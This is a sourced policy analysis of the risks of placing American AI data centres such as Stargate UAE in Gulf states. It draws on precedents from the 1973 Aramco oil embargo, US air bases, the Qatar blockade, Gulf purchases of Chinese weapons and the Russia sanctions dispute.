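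A large cloud company can shift work to its data centres abroad, but government services are harder to move because a state often wants its sensitive data to stay under its own laws. One solution is a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad that the host country's officials may not enter without permission. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in one in Luxembourg since 2019, but no Gulf state has such an arrangement yet, according to EnterpriseAM. If an attack destroyed part of Stargate UAE, the Emirati government would therefore have a strong reason to claim what was left for its own ministries, ahead of foreign customers.

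### The threat to Stargate UAE and the revised campus

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight," that supposedly showed the construction site. Two sources later told Reuters that the site was indeed near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that was not public knowledge at the time. Iran had targeted the base during the war, so attackers already had a reason to aim at the area.

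Soon after the first Iranian attacks, Emirati officials began reviewing their plan for a single campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). In September six people familiar with the project described the changes to Reuters. The first gigawatt is likely to stay on that campus, with some added protection against air attack, and the rest will probably go to several other locations. Officials were also considering building some facilities underground. Those holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north and northeast of the country.

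The new design includes missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling. The sources all spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or what the changes would cost. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the new design. It replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the standards for critical infrastructure of this size.

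Spreading out the campus would limit the damage from any single attack. If the builders divided 5 GW equally among ten sites, losing one would remove a tenth of the capacity. But if the sites shared a vulnerable power station or cable, an attacker could still disable several at once without touching the buildings. Dispersal also makes oversight harder. Inspectors checking for missing chips would have to visit ten sites instead of one, and some might be inside mountains alongside Emirati military data, where the UAE would be least willing to admit foreigners.

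Ordinary protection is affordable. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM estimate that advanced security can add up to 5 per cent to construction costs. At the Emirati building cost of about $11 million per megawatt, that is up to $550 million for a gigawatt, compared with a total price of $30 billion for Stargate UAE. Interceptors and underground halls would presumably cost much more.

The war has not stopped companies from building data centres in the Middle East, which has roughly 1 GW of capacity and another 2.2 GW under construction. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that Ukraine had shown how to expand computing infrastructure during a war. But Ukraine has not had to defend anything like a gigawatt AI cluster, and companies can build elsewhere if insurers or lenders lose confidence in the Gulf. Daniel Benaim, a former American official now at the same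 institute, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had long advertised themselves as safe havens.

### Why China did not step in

China had a lot to lose from the war because the wider Gulf, including Iran and Iraq, supplies more than half of its crude oil imports and about 30 per cent of its liquefied natural gas. Yet China did little to protect its Gulf partners, which frustrated them, according to Meiton and Jerdén, who interviewed five specialists on China's relations with the Gulf.

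They give several reasons for China's restraint. It has built up oil reserves, renewable energy and other sources of supply, so it could cushion the shortage, and it could secure passage for its own ships. It is also traditionally reluctant to take on military responsibilities far from home, and the Middle East is not among its vital strategic interests.

China also had little reason to pay for a naval force of its own to keep sea lanes open, because it could rely on the American one. By December, according to CBS News, the American military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels carrying 2 billion barrels of crude out of the Gulf in recent months. Before the war, nearly nine-tenths of the crude passing through Hormuz was bound for Asia, so much of this oil probably went to China and its neighbours.

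Meiton and Jerdén conclude that Gulf governments therefore do not see China as an alternative protector. But the war has made China more attractive to them in other ways. The US started a war they had opposed, and they want more partners to balance American and Israeli power in the region. They are likely to look to China for trade, technology and diplomatic support while continuing to depend on American air defences.

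### From Iran to China

Iran was attacking the Gulf states, so helping the United States also served their own defence. In a confrontation between Washington and Beijing, China would have little reason to bomb countries that sell it oil, but it could pressure them by threatening to buy less oil or to hold up investments and supplies. The UAE's willingness to fight Iran is therefore weak evidence that it would accept large economic losses to help Washington against a country that had not attacked it.

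China's passivity in 2026 is also a poor guide to how it would act in its own dispute with the US. It stayed out of a war in which it had no vital interest. If American companies were using Gulf data centres to pull ahead during an AI takeoff, Beijing might well see a threat to its vital interests and put far more effort into pressuring the hosts than it has ever put into protecting them.

The two crises could also happen together. If the US were fighting or preparing to fight in the Pacific, it would want ships and missile interceptors there, leaving fewer for the Gulf. Iran could then threaten the same data centres again while their main protector was busy elsewhere. A host without enough air defences of its own might try to make itself a less attractive target, for example by asking American companies to suspend any work for the US military.

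## American oil concessions and air bases on Gulf soil

The Gulf states hosted American oil companies and air bases long before data centres. In October 1973 Saudi Arabia ordered Aramco, the mostly American-owned oil company, to stop supplying the United States, including its armed forces, and the company obeyed. The kingdom then bought Aramco in stages and kept its American experts. In 2003 Saudi Arabia limited what American aircraft could do from its territory during the invasion of Iraq, and the US moved its regional air command to Qatar. Oil fields and bases differ from data centres in important ways, but their history shows how Gulf rulers have treated American assets that Washington considered vital.

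### Why Aramco enforced an embargo on its own country

Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company, grew out of a concession that Standard Oil of California, now Chevron, obtained from the Saudi king in 1933. Chevron later shared ownership of Aramco with Texaco, Exxon and Mobil. In January 1973 the Saudi government acquired a 25 per cent stake, leaving the four American companies with 75 per cent, according to McMurray's *Energy to the World* (2024), a history published by Aramco's American arm.

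In May 1973 King Faisal threatened to nationalise Aramco's operations unless the US changed its policy towards Israel. Aramco's four American shareholders then lobbied Washington for six months and reported back to the king, according to JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974), an article on a US Senate inquiry into multinational companies. A staff investigator told the senators that Aramco was an "instrument" of the Saudi government. The inquiry's chief counsel said it had found no evidence that the lobbying changed American policy.

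Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. After Richard Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, Saudi Arabia announced on 20 October that it was cutting off all oil to the US. It soon extended the ban to fuel for the American military, according to the Department of Defense's *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*. The Pentagon had to find another 300,000 barrels a day from domestic supplies, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that November. Aramco had to certify that every barrel it shipped went to a permitted destination. In memoirs quoted in Medina Publishing's *John Kemp of Reuters recalls the oil embargo of '73* (2014), its chief executive, Frank Jungers, recalled setting up a small group to check the shipments.

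Aramco obeyed mainly because the Saudi government controlled its only source of crude oil and could take over the company. Jungers also argued that nationalisation would end American influence over Saudi oil policy and leave the US less secure. Some senators called the company disloyal. Obeying cost Aramco's owners little money, though. The price of Saudi light crude rose from $3.01 a barrel to $11.65 in three months, and Exxon's profit for 1973 was the largest any corporation had ever made, according to Sampson in *The Reckoning*.

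If the US government had owned part of Aramco, it might not have made much difference. The Roosevelt administration tried to buy the whole company in 1943, but the owners refused to sell even a third, according to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a chapter of the Senate inquiry's report. The British government owned half of BP. When Prime Minister Edward Heath told BP not to cut supplies to Britain in October 1973, Sir Eric Drake of BP replied that he needed written instructions specifying which other countries should go short. Heath backed down. A written order might have worked, but the government would have had to take responsibility for the shortages abroad and for any Saudi retaliation.

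In January 1974 the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, told the American ambassador that the king had agreed to make a secret exception for the US Navy and resume oil supplies to the Sixth and Seventh Fleets. The oil would change hands outside the kingdom to keep it out of Saudi records. On the Saudi side, only the king, Yamani and Yamani's deputy knew. Then Jungers passed the instruction to the ministry's staff, one of whom flew to Europe to question Yamani. Yamani denied giving the order and the arrangement collapsed, according to Akins (1974), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*. Jungers's memoirs also mention a secret exception for Navy jet fuel, which may have been part of the same arrangement. The episode suggests that a Gulf ruler may be more flexible in private than in public, but that an American operator cannot rely on a favour the ruler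 has to deny.

The companies obeyed the embargo but softened some of its effects. American imports of Arab oil fell by 98 per cent, from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000 by February, which cut total American supply by 7.4 per cent. The Netherlands was also under embargo, but Shell tripled its deliveries there from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, so the Dutch shortage was no worse than average. Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who studied the episode, told the Senate inquiry that the embargo would have been harder to enforce if Saudi Arabia had dealt with a hundred companies instead of four.

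Washington had few means of forcing the Saudis to back down. Its only permanent naval force in the Gulf was a command ship and two destroyers. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger considered using marines to seize Abu Dhabi, and later said he had been prepared to. In *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Akins described discussing with Aramco staff how the oil fields might be destroyed, as part of a paper on a possible American invasion.

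The embargo ended in March 1974, after Secretary of State Henry Kissinger negotiated a disengagement between Israel and Egypt. The following month the Pentagon began preparing a survey of Saudi defence needs, and in 1976 the two countries agreed a $1.4 billion deal to equip two Saudi brigades with tanks, armoured vehicles and missiles. Defence ties grew closer even though Saudi Arabia had cut off fuel to the American military. Washington wanted reliable access to Saudi oil and hoped that tying the Saudi economy to its own would discourage another embargo.

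### How Saudi Arabia bought the company

The Saudi government originally agreed to take over Aramco slowly. An agreement of December 1972, which Abu Dhabi and Qatar also signed for their own oil, was to raise the government's share from 25 per cent to 51 per cent by 1982. After the embargo, Saudi Arabia took 60 per cent in 1974, eight years ahead of schedule. In 1980 it signed an agreement to buy the rest, with financial effect from 1976. According to Saudi Aramco's company history page *1980s*, the purchase covered Aramco's concession rights, production and facilities. In November 1988 the government announced a state company to take formal control, after what the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role* called a 15-year effort to reduce the American companies' role in the industry.

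Yamani had proposed buying into the oil companies as an alternative to the nationalisations under way in Algeria, Libya and Iraq. He wanted to keep the Western companies' system for trading and marketing oil because he feared that governments selling on their own would undercut one another. Saudi Arabia also needed the companies' engineers and managers, since Saudis held only 12 per cent of Aramco's management jobs in 1972.

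The American staff therefore stayed after the government gained a majority. An American, John Kelberer, became chairman and chief executive in 1978, and the first Saudi president, Ali Al-Naimi, took office in 1984. The former owners did much of the advanced exploration work in the US and Europe until Aramco moved it to a new centre in Dhahran, which opened in 1983. McMurray calls this the smoothest transfer to national ownership the world had seen. A company history could be expected to say so, but an American did still run Aramco years after the government took control, which supports the claim.

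Before the sale was complete, some of Aramco's managers had begun to put Saudi interests ahead of the shareholders'. Jungers took on a national gas system that the American owners saw as a distraction, and an electricity grid that they firmly opposed. He thought these projects would make the company more important to the kingdom. His disputes with the board contributed to his departure in 1978. Microsoft or Oracle could face a similar problem if their Gulf managers' success came to depend on good relations with the host.

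### What American aircraft could do from Gulf bases

American forces went to Saudi Arabia at the Saudi government's request during the 1991 Gulf War and stayed to patrol the skies over southern Iraq. After the 1996 bombing of the Khobar Towers housing complex killed 19 American airmen, Prince Sultan Air Base, south of Riyadh, became the centre of the American presence, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Americans officially end era at PSAB*. It was the Air Force's biggest expeditionary base for seven years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Short, Strange Life of PSAB*.

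The US ran the air war in Afghanistan from a command centre in Saudi Arabia that entered service in 2001. In February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, the Saudis were limiting the number of Americans who could staff it, according to StrategyPage's *Support* (2003).

Each Gulf host set its own terms for the Iraq war. The Washington Institute reported during the fighting that Kuwait and Oman allowed unrestricted flights and basing of combat aircraft, and that Qatar gave full basing rights at Al Udeid. The UAE allowed only reconnaissance aircraft. Saudi Arabia let the Americans use a command centre and fly tankers, surveillance and rescue aircraft, and planes that attacked air defences. Aircraft carriers, the smaller Gulf states and captured bases in Iraq had to make up for Saudi restrictions on other aircraft.

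At the height of the war, the headquarters in Saudi Arabia handled as many as 2,700 missions a day, according to SpaceDaily. The kingdom housed the command of the air war but kept out many of the aircraft that fought it. This let it help Washington and still say that it was not a base for the bombing. Gulf governments tried to make a similar distinction before the 2026 war by at first refusing to let anyone attack Iran from their territory.

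In late April 2003, after the main fighting in Iraq, the US moved its air command from Saudi Arabia to Al Udeid in Qatar. *U.S. aircraft leaving Saudi Arabian base* (Garamone, 2003) reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called the withdrawal a "mutual agreement" and said the fall of the Iraqi government had made the region safer. *US pulls air force out of main base in Saudi Arabia* (AFP, 2003) also pointed to worsening relations after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Saudi reluctance over the war. Both explanations are plausible, since the US had less need for a base whose host restricted its use.

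The move to Al Udeid was easy because the Air Force was already using the base to run operations in Afghanistan and the Horn of Africa. It planned to remove most of the computers from Prince Sultan but leave the wiring, so that it could reinstall them later. Nearly two decades later it set up a new unit there, as Wilkes reported in *378th AEG stands up at PSAB*. A Saudi restriction in the middle of the air campaign would have been much harder to deal with. An AI company with spare computing capacity in another country would be in a similar position to the Air Force in 2003. Without that capacity, it would have to accept the host's terms or stop work.

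### Qatar under blockade

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar, which hosts Al Udeid, and closed their airspace and ports to the country. Saudi Arabia also shut Qatar's only land border. The four states accused Qatar of supporting terrorism, which it denied, and issued thirteen demands, including closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera, closing a Turkish military base and reducing ties with Iran.

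Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain were American security partners, and so was Qatar, the country they were isolating. About 10,000 American troops were at Qatar's Al Udeid air base. Donald Trump at first publicly backed the blockade, while the Pentagon went on working with Qatar and flying from the base. Hosting American forces did not protect Qatar from its neighbours' economic pressure or guarantee the American president's support. The base may have helped deter an invasion, though there is no way to be sure.

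Qatar turned to Turkey, which sent food and more troops, and to Iran, which sent food and opened its airspace to Qatari flights. Qatar restored full diplomatic relations with Iran in August 2017. When the blockade ended in January 2021, Al Jazeera was still broadcasting and the Turkish base was still open.

Throughout these years Qatar continued to host American forces and offered to expand Al Udeid. Its isolation gave it more reason both to keep those forces and to deal with Iran, America's main enemy in the region. In a US-China confrontation, a Gulf host cut off from American supplies could likewise buy from China without asking American companies to leave.

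A blockade would also be a problem for a data centre. During the dispute, most flights to Doha had to pass through Iranian airspace, which would be an awkward route for chips under American export controls. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could interfere with each other's supplies in a future quarrel, but both have much longer coastlines than Qatar and would be harder to isolate.

### How far the comparison with data centres holds

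| | Oil field | Air base | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner can move | None of the oil in the ground | Aircraft, staff and equipment, but not runways | Models over a network and chips by air, but not buildings or power supply |
| What it needs from abroad | Some equipment and expertise | Aircraft, crews, weapons and parts | New chips, spare parts, software and often models |
| What happens if it stands idle | The oil remains available to sell later | The site can reopen later | The chips lose value and the lost computing time is gone |
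| Who protects it | Mainly the host | The host and American troops | The host and civilian guards |
| What the host could use alone | The oil, if it has enough skilled workers | The runways and buildings | The chips, for as long as it can maintain them |

A Gulf state would gain much less from withholding computing than Saudi Arabia gained from withholding oil. Saudi Arabia had 21 per cent of world oil exports in 1973, so its cuts helped drive up the price of the oil it still sold. Its oil earnings rose from $8.5 billion that year to $35 billion in 1974. The Gulf has too little of the world's computing capacity for a shutdown to raise prices much, and the host would lose the income for good.

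A host would lose less by cutting off only the US military, and this is the part of the 1973 precedent that applies most directly. In 2003 Saudi Arabia similarly restricted some kinds of military activity instead of closing the base. Such distinctions are harder to enforce in a data centre. A Saudi officer could see whether a tanker or a bomber was taking off, but an Emirati official looking at a rack of chips could not tell whether they were analysing targets or answering customer emails. The host would have to trust the operator's records or demand that the operator drop certain customers altogether.

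Saudi Arabia's gradual purchase of Aramco also makes less sense as a model for chips. Seven years passed between the first Saudi stake and the final agreement, and the oil was still valuable at the end. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, a seven-year-old cluster would have less than a tenth of the performance of a new one bought for the same money (1 ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ 0.09). A host that wants lasting benefits needs a continuing supply of new chips more than it needs to own the ones it already has.

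Saudi Arabia could also do more of Aramco's work itself than a Gulf state could do in an American AI data centre. In 1971 Saudis made up 82 per cent of the company's workforce. A host could probably keep the power and cooling running without foreigners, and its own engineers could run freely available models on the chips. But it would depend on foreign companies for many repairs and updates. An American operator could also cancel passwords or delete its models from abroad before the host gained control of the machines, whereas the Aramco companies had no comparable way to lock the Saudis out of an oil well.

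American soldiers make it harder for a host government to interfere with a base than with a data centre. A government that wanted to stop work at Al Udeid by force would have to confront armed Americans, but it could stop work at a data centre by sending the police or an official with a court order. Acting against civilian engineers would still damage relations with Washington, but it would be less likely to lead to fighting. Soldiers also attract attacks, as Khobar Towers showed, so stationing them at data centres could make the sites less safe.

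Whether the operator obeys the host or Washington depends partly on where the rest of its business is. Aramco could not operate without Saudi oil, so the threat to take over its concession outweighed American anger. Microsoft and Oracle earn most of their money outside the Gulf and have more to fear from American courts and regulators than Aramco had from the Senate. G42 is more like Aramco, because its parent company, main data centres and most important government customers are in the UAE. If Washington and Abu Dhabi gave G42 conflicting orders, it would probably follow Abu Dhabi's, even if it had become an American company on paper.

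## Chinese drones, missiles and military sites

Gulf governments that host American forces have also bought weapons from China, sometimes in secret. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese ballistic missiles in the 1980s and later built a missile factory, apparently with Chinese help. Both Saudi Arabia and the UAE have bought Chinese armed drones. In 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that China was building a military site in an Emirati port, while Washington and Abu Dhabi were still negotiating a sale of F-35 fighters. Chinese weapons are a tiny part of the Gulf states' arms imports, but the disputes over them show what Washington has been able to stop, and for how long.

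### Saudi Arabia's secret missile purchase

In July 1985 Prince Bandar bin Sultan, the Saudi ambassador to Washington, made a surprise visit to China. Congress had just rejected a Saudi request for F-15 fighters and short-range Lance missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Threat to Mideast Military Balance* reported that American analysts later concluded Bandar had agreed in principle to buy Chinese DF-3 missiles. The DF-3, which NATO calls the CSS-2, had a range of nearly 2,000 miles, and China had designed it to carry a nuclear warhead. The two governments settled the details in 1986, although Saudi Arabia still recognised Taiwan's government instead of Beijing's.

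Washington did not detect Saudi Arabia's missile deal with China for nearly two years. In early March 1988 an American official who tracked airstrips around the world noticed that a new one in the Saudi desert looked like a Chinese missile site. Intelligence analysts had been watching Iran and had paid less attention to Saudi Arabia, a longtime friend of the US. Inspectors checking on American chips could likewise pay too little attention to a host they trust.

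American officials estimated that Saudi Arabia had bought 20 to 24 missiles, though The Soufan Center, a New York research organisation, says it was 50. Meick (2014), in *China's Reported Ballistic Missile Sale to Saudi Arabia*, a staff report for a US congressional commission, puts the price at $3 billion to $3.5 billion. China also reportedly helped build at least two missile bases and sent military personnel to maintain and operate the missiles and train Saudi crews.

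The Reagan administration confronted the Saudis on 6 March, and they assured it that the missiles had no nuclear warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Saudi Arabia then promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would not let Americans see the missiles. King Fahd also asked Washington to replace its ambassador, Hume Horan, who had delivered the official complaint. The State Department confirmed that Horan would not return to Riyadh, the Los Angeles Times reported. Saudi Arabia kept the missiles, and American forces fought Iraq from Saudi bases three years later.

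The missiles were of little military use with ordinary explosives, because half of them would probably land more than a kilometre from the target. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Bandar later said King Fahd had decided against firing them at Iraq in 1991 because they were too inaccurate and would have killed civilians.

### From buying missiles to making them

In 2014 Newsweek reported that Saudi Arabia had bought a newer Chinese missile, the DF-21, in 2007. Neither government confirmed the sale. The DF-21 has a shorter range than the DF-3, but it is more accurate and crews can move it by road. According to Meick, Washington apparently knew about the purchase and accepted it after CIA experts confirmed that the missiles were not designed for nuclear warheads. Washington therefore seems to have been more concerned about nuclear capability than about the missiles' Chinese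 origin.

Saudi Arabia has since begun to make missiles itself. In 2019 researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies identified a plant near Dawadmi, west of Riyadh, that appeared to have been built with Chinese help. In *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles*, Lewis and Schmerler (2021) found a pit there in satellite images. Workers use such pits to burn solid rocket fuel left over from production, so the plant had probably started making missiles. In *Saudis Begin Making Ballistic Missiles With Chinese Help*, Malsin and Said (2021) reported that the kingdom had imported sensitive missile technology from the Chinese military, citing Saudi advisers and officials familiar with American intelligence.

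A Chinese official said the cooperation broke no international law and did not spread weapons of mass destruction, according to Israel Hayom (2021). The satellite images are not enough to determine whose missile design the plant uses, and Saudi Arabia had also approached several other countries about missiles.

The Soufan Center points out that American law and non-proliferation commitments prevent the US from selling ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia. Other suppliers risk secondary sanctions, which are American penalties on foreign companies that deal with a sanctioned party. Saudi Arabia can avoid both obstacles by making the missiles in its own factory, if someone supplies the expertise.

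### Armed drones that Washington would not sell

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement, founded in 1987, under which the US and other countries limit exports of systems that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The US applied it to large drones as well as missiles, and for years refused to sell Gulf states armed drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper. China is not a member, though it has promised to follow the rules.

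Chinese companies offered two similar drones, the Wing Loong and the CH-4. The UAE bought 25 Wing Loong I drones between 2013 and 2017 and later 15 Wing Loong IIs, while Saudi Arabia received 50 Wing Loong IIs between 2017 and 2022, according to Segev (2026) in *Chinese Defense Exports to the Middle East*. The Chinese drones were cheaper than American ones, arrived sooner and came with fewer restrictions on use (Al-Monitor, 2026). Wing Loongs also reached the civil wars in Libya and Sudan, where an American supplier might well have forbidden the use of its drones.

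The Gulf states have bought other Chinese equipment on a modest scale. The UAE has acquired rocket launchers, howitzers and 12 L-15 training jets, and Saudi Arabia bought 81 howitzers for about $200 million. Segev cites a March 2026 report of a much larger deal, worth $5 billion, to make about 48 Wing Loong-3 drones a year in Saudi Arabia. In about a year, the factory would make as many drones as the Wing Loong-2s the kingdom received from China in six years. Al-Monitor reports that Iran's attacks have added to Gulf demand for affordable air defences that can be expanded quickly, which gives Chinese manufacturers a new opportunity.

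### China's share of Gulf arms imports

The best public figures on the arms trade come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It measures the volume of major weapons delivered, rather than the prices paid, using a common unit for everything from missiles to frigates. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) lists each state's main suppliers for 2021 to 2025.

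| Importer | Share of world arms imports | American share of its imports | Next two suppliers | China's share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 6.8% | 77% | Spain 9.5%, France 4.6% | about 1% |
| Qatar | 6.4% | 48% | Italy 21%, Britain 17% | about 1% |
| UAE | 2.7% | 42% | France 18%, South Korea 10% | about 3% |

The last column is an upper limit worked out from regional totals. The Middle East took 26 per cent of the world's arms imports, and China supplied 0.3 per cent of the region's share, according to SIPRI. If every one of those Chinese weapons had gone to the UAE, they would have made up about 3 per cent of Emirati imports:

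0.003 × 26% ≈ 0.08% of world imports

0.08 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 3%

The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent for Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Each limit assumes that one country received everything, so the true shares must be lower for at least two of the three states.

Part of the peak in Saudi drone deliveries came before 2021, but the US was also by far the larger arms supplier over a longer period. By Segev's count, Saudi Arabia received about 330 million of SIPRI's units from China between 2016 and 2025, and 19.3 billion from the US, nearly 60 times as much.

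These figures exclude small arms and ammunition, and they may miss secret deals and technical help at a missile factory. They cover only deliveries, so they do not yet include the reported Wing Loong-3 factory. But even if China's real share were several times larger, it would still be far smaller than the US share.

### The building at Khalifa port

The Chinese shipping company COSCO built a container terminal at Khalifa port, about 50 miles from the city of Abu Dhabi. In January 2020, three Chinese navy ships stopped at the port for five days, and the visitors also went to a nearby Emirati military base, according to *Dire Straits*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The stop was one of many that supported China's anti-piracy patrols, so the visit alone is not evidence of a planned base.

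In 2021 American intelligence agencies spotted a huge hole at the port, apparently for a building of several storeys. The site was later covered from view, according to Middle East Eye's *US pressed UAE to halt construction at Chinese port project*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. CNN (2021) reported that American officials had also seen ships disguised as commercial vessels enter the port, and recognised them as a type that the Chinese military uses to intercept communications. The US had thousands of troops at an air base 20 miles outside Abu Dhabi, so it had good reason to worry about a listening post.

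The UAE stopped the construction after American officials threatened to end the F-35 sale, according to the Middle East Institute's account of the Journal's reporting. The New Arab's *Work on suspected 'Chinese military base' in UAE abandoned after US intervention* (2021) reports that the Emirati embassy in Washington denied the country had ever planned or discussed hosting a Chinese base. In December Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser to the president, confirmed the halt and the American objections behind it, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE halts construction at Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi*. Abu Dhabi maintained that the building was not military, so it could give Washington what it wanted without accusing Beijing of anything.

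The halt may have lasted only about a year. According to leaked documents, American intelligence detected construction again in December 2022. The Washington Post reported on the documents in April 2023, and Porter's *China is pushing ahead with a planned military base in the UAE* also describes them. Al-Mashareq (2023) wrote that three Emirati officers had confirmed the resumption, but the news site reportedly has US military sponsorship, so its report adds little independent support. The leaked documents are good evidence of what American analysts believed, but they do not prove what the construction was for.

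By then Washington could no longer threaten to end the F-35 sale, because the UAE had already abandoned it. If construction did resume, Abu Dhabi had most likely stopped work to protect the purchase and had less reason to hold back once it was gone. The 2023 agreement over G42 depends on a similar reward, but the chips arrive in instalments, so Washington can keep threatening to stop them.

American agencies could monitor the construction at Khalifa by satellite because it required a large excavation, but satellite images would not show a Chinese customer renting computing in an Emirati data centre.

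### F-35s for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

The US had agreed to the Emirati sale after Abu Dhabi established diplomatic relations with Israel in 2020. The Biden administration then reviewed it as the UAE's military, intelligence and technology ties with China grew. The UAE had stopped work at Khalifa before its officials abandoned the purchase in December 2021, so that concession had not been enough to secure the aircraft. This may have made Abu Dhabi more cautious about making concessions before it got anything in return.

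Saudi Arabia is now trying to buy the F-35 too. In November 2025 Donald Trump announced a sale that now covers 48 of the jets and a spare engine for $24 billion. The State Department sent it to two congressional committees for informal approval in June 2026. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials feared China could use its ties with the kingdom to learn the aircraft's secrets, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal*. They worried most about its radar and surveillance technology.

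The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, issued a broad warning about the risk in the autumn of 2025 and completed another assessment several months before the newspaper's report, according to Yeni Şafak's *US intelligence warns China could access F-35 tech via Saudi Arabia*. The later assessment examined Chinese military access to Saudi bases, the kingdom's use of Chinese telecoms equipment, and whether Riyadh would keep Chinese military and intelligence personnel away from facilities connected to the jets.

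American intelligence officials recommended allowing only Saudi and American citizens, including civilian contractors, into the places that house the F-35's most sensitive systems, according to the Israeli news site Arutz Sheva. A similar rule at a Saudi data centre would keep out Chinese engineers working for a shared contractor, but it would not stop anyone from logging in from abroad.

Trump went ahead with the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia even though Chinese companies supply the kingdom's networks and the Chinese military has helped with the Saudi missile programme. Congress could still delay the deal, and the administration might use the war to justify a faster approval. If Riyadh gets the jets without cutting any of these ties, it will have reason to expect Washington to tolerate Chinese cloud companies near American chips too.

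### Why Gulf states buy Chinese weapons

Gulf states may be making these purchases to get weapons that the US refuses to sell, to bargain with Washington, or to build an alternative to American supply.

Gulf states have bought Chinese weapons mostly to fill gaps in what the United States would sell them. Saudi Arabia went to Beijing in 1985 just after Congress refused its request, and Gulf states bought Chinese drones when they could not get American ones. China's very small share of their arms imports fits this pattern. Training jets and howitzers fit it less well because Western companies also sell them, so price or good relations with Beijing may have mattered in those purchases. If Gulf companies approach computing the same way, they will keep choosing American chips while they can get them and turn to Huawei when Washington holds up deliveries.

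Segev suggests that Middle Eastern governments can also use the possibility of buying Chinese weapons to press Washington to relax its restrictions. The import shares cannot rule this out, since a small purchase may be enough to make a threat believable. But a secret purchase puts no pressure on Washington, and Saudi Arabia hid its DF-3 deal for as long as it could. Open purchases would suit bargaining better, but American officials have warned that buying Chinese weapons would harm defence cooperation. Chatham House's *China will benefit from the Iran war* (2026) mentions influence in Beijing as a further benefit of such purchases. It suggests that Saudi Arabia and the UAE may expand defence ties with China in areas that Washington does not consider threatening.

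The import shares are strong evidence against China becoming an alternative supplier. SIPRI says China has tried to sell more arms to the Middle East but had not succeeded by 2025. The UAE has diversified more than Saudi Arabia, but mostly towards American allies. At the end of 2025 it had 79 combat aircraft on order from France, and it had recently received air-defence systems from Israel and South Korea as well as the US. Saudi Arabia's missile factory is a partial exception, because it gives the kingdom a weapon whose supply Washington cannot cut off.

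### Why air defence ties a buyer more closely than drones

A Gulf air force can add a few dozen Chinese drones without changing much else, because a separate unit can fly them from its own ground stations. If China stopped supplying parts, the country would lose some ability to watch and attack its enemies, but its cities would be no easier to hit.

All six GCC states use American air defence systems, including Patriot and THAAD, which can shoot down ballistic missiles. Sensors, computers and launchers must work together to detect an incoming missile, predict its path and fire an interceptor in time to meet it. A state that switched to Chinese equipment would have to retrain its crews and replace the connections between its radars and launchers while still defending itself. Washington has also warned its partners that American weapons could not operate alongside Chinese communications systems,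 according to Segev.

Armed forces choose equipment that works together, plan around it, and rely on the supplier for spare parts and training, so buying from the same supplier again is easier than switching. Segev calls the Middle East a "captive market" for this reason. *The Gulf's China Conundrum*, from the NUS Middle East Institute, notes that the US has also shared intelligence with Gulf states for decades. Buying a radar from China would not bring the same intelligence sharing.

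The Gulf states depend even more urgently on American interceptors. SIPRI researchers estimate that defenders have probably fired several air-defence missiles for each Iranian missile or drone they stopped. The manufacturer of the Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor made about 620 in 2025 for all its customers. At two per target, a year's production would stop about 310 missiles. A data centre could run for years without new chips, but a Patriot battery under heavy attack could run out of interceptors within days. During a war, Washington's control over interceptors would therefore give it more influence over a Gulf host than its control over chips.

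That influence depends on the US having interceptors to send. The manufacturer does not plan to reach production of about 2,000 a year until 2032, and SIPRI expects the US to supply its own forces before its customers when stocks are short. If a war in the Pacific used up those stocks, Washington would gain little by threatening to withhold missiles that the host did not expect to receive.

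## The refusal to join sanctions on Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US asked its partners to condemn the invasion, join its sanctions and help hold down oil prices. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar imposed no sanctions, even though they relied on American air defences, and Dubai became a base for Russian money and trade. In October 2022 Saudi Arabia and Russia led a cut in oil production that Washington had tried to delay. But Emirati banks and regulators gave way when the US threatened particular banks and companies.

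### Votes at the United Nations

The day after the invasion, the US and Albania put a resolution to the Security Council demanding that Russia withdraw. Eleven of the fifteen members voted for it, Russia vetoed it, and China, India and the UAE abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*. The Emirati ambassador, Lana Nusseibeh, supported the draft's emphasis on international law but called the result "a foregone conclusion" and said avenues for dialogue must stay open.

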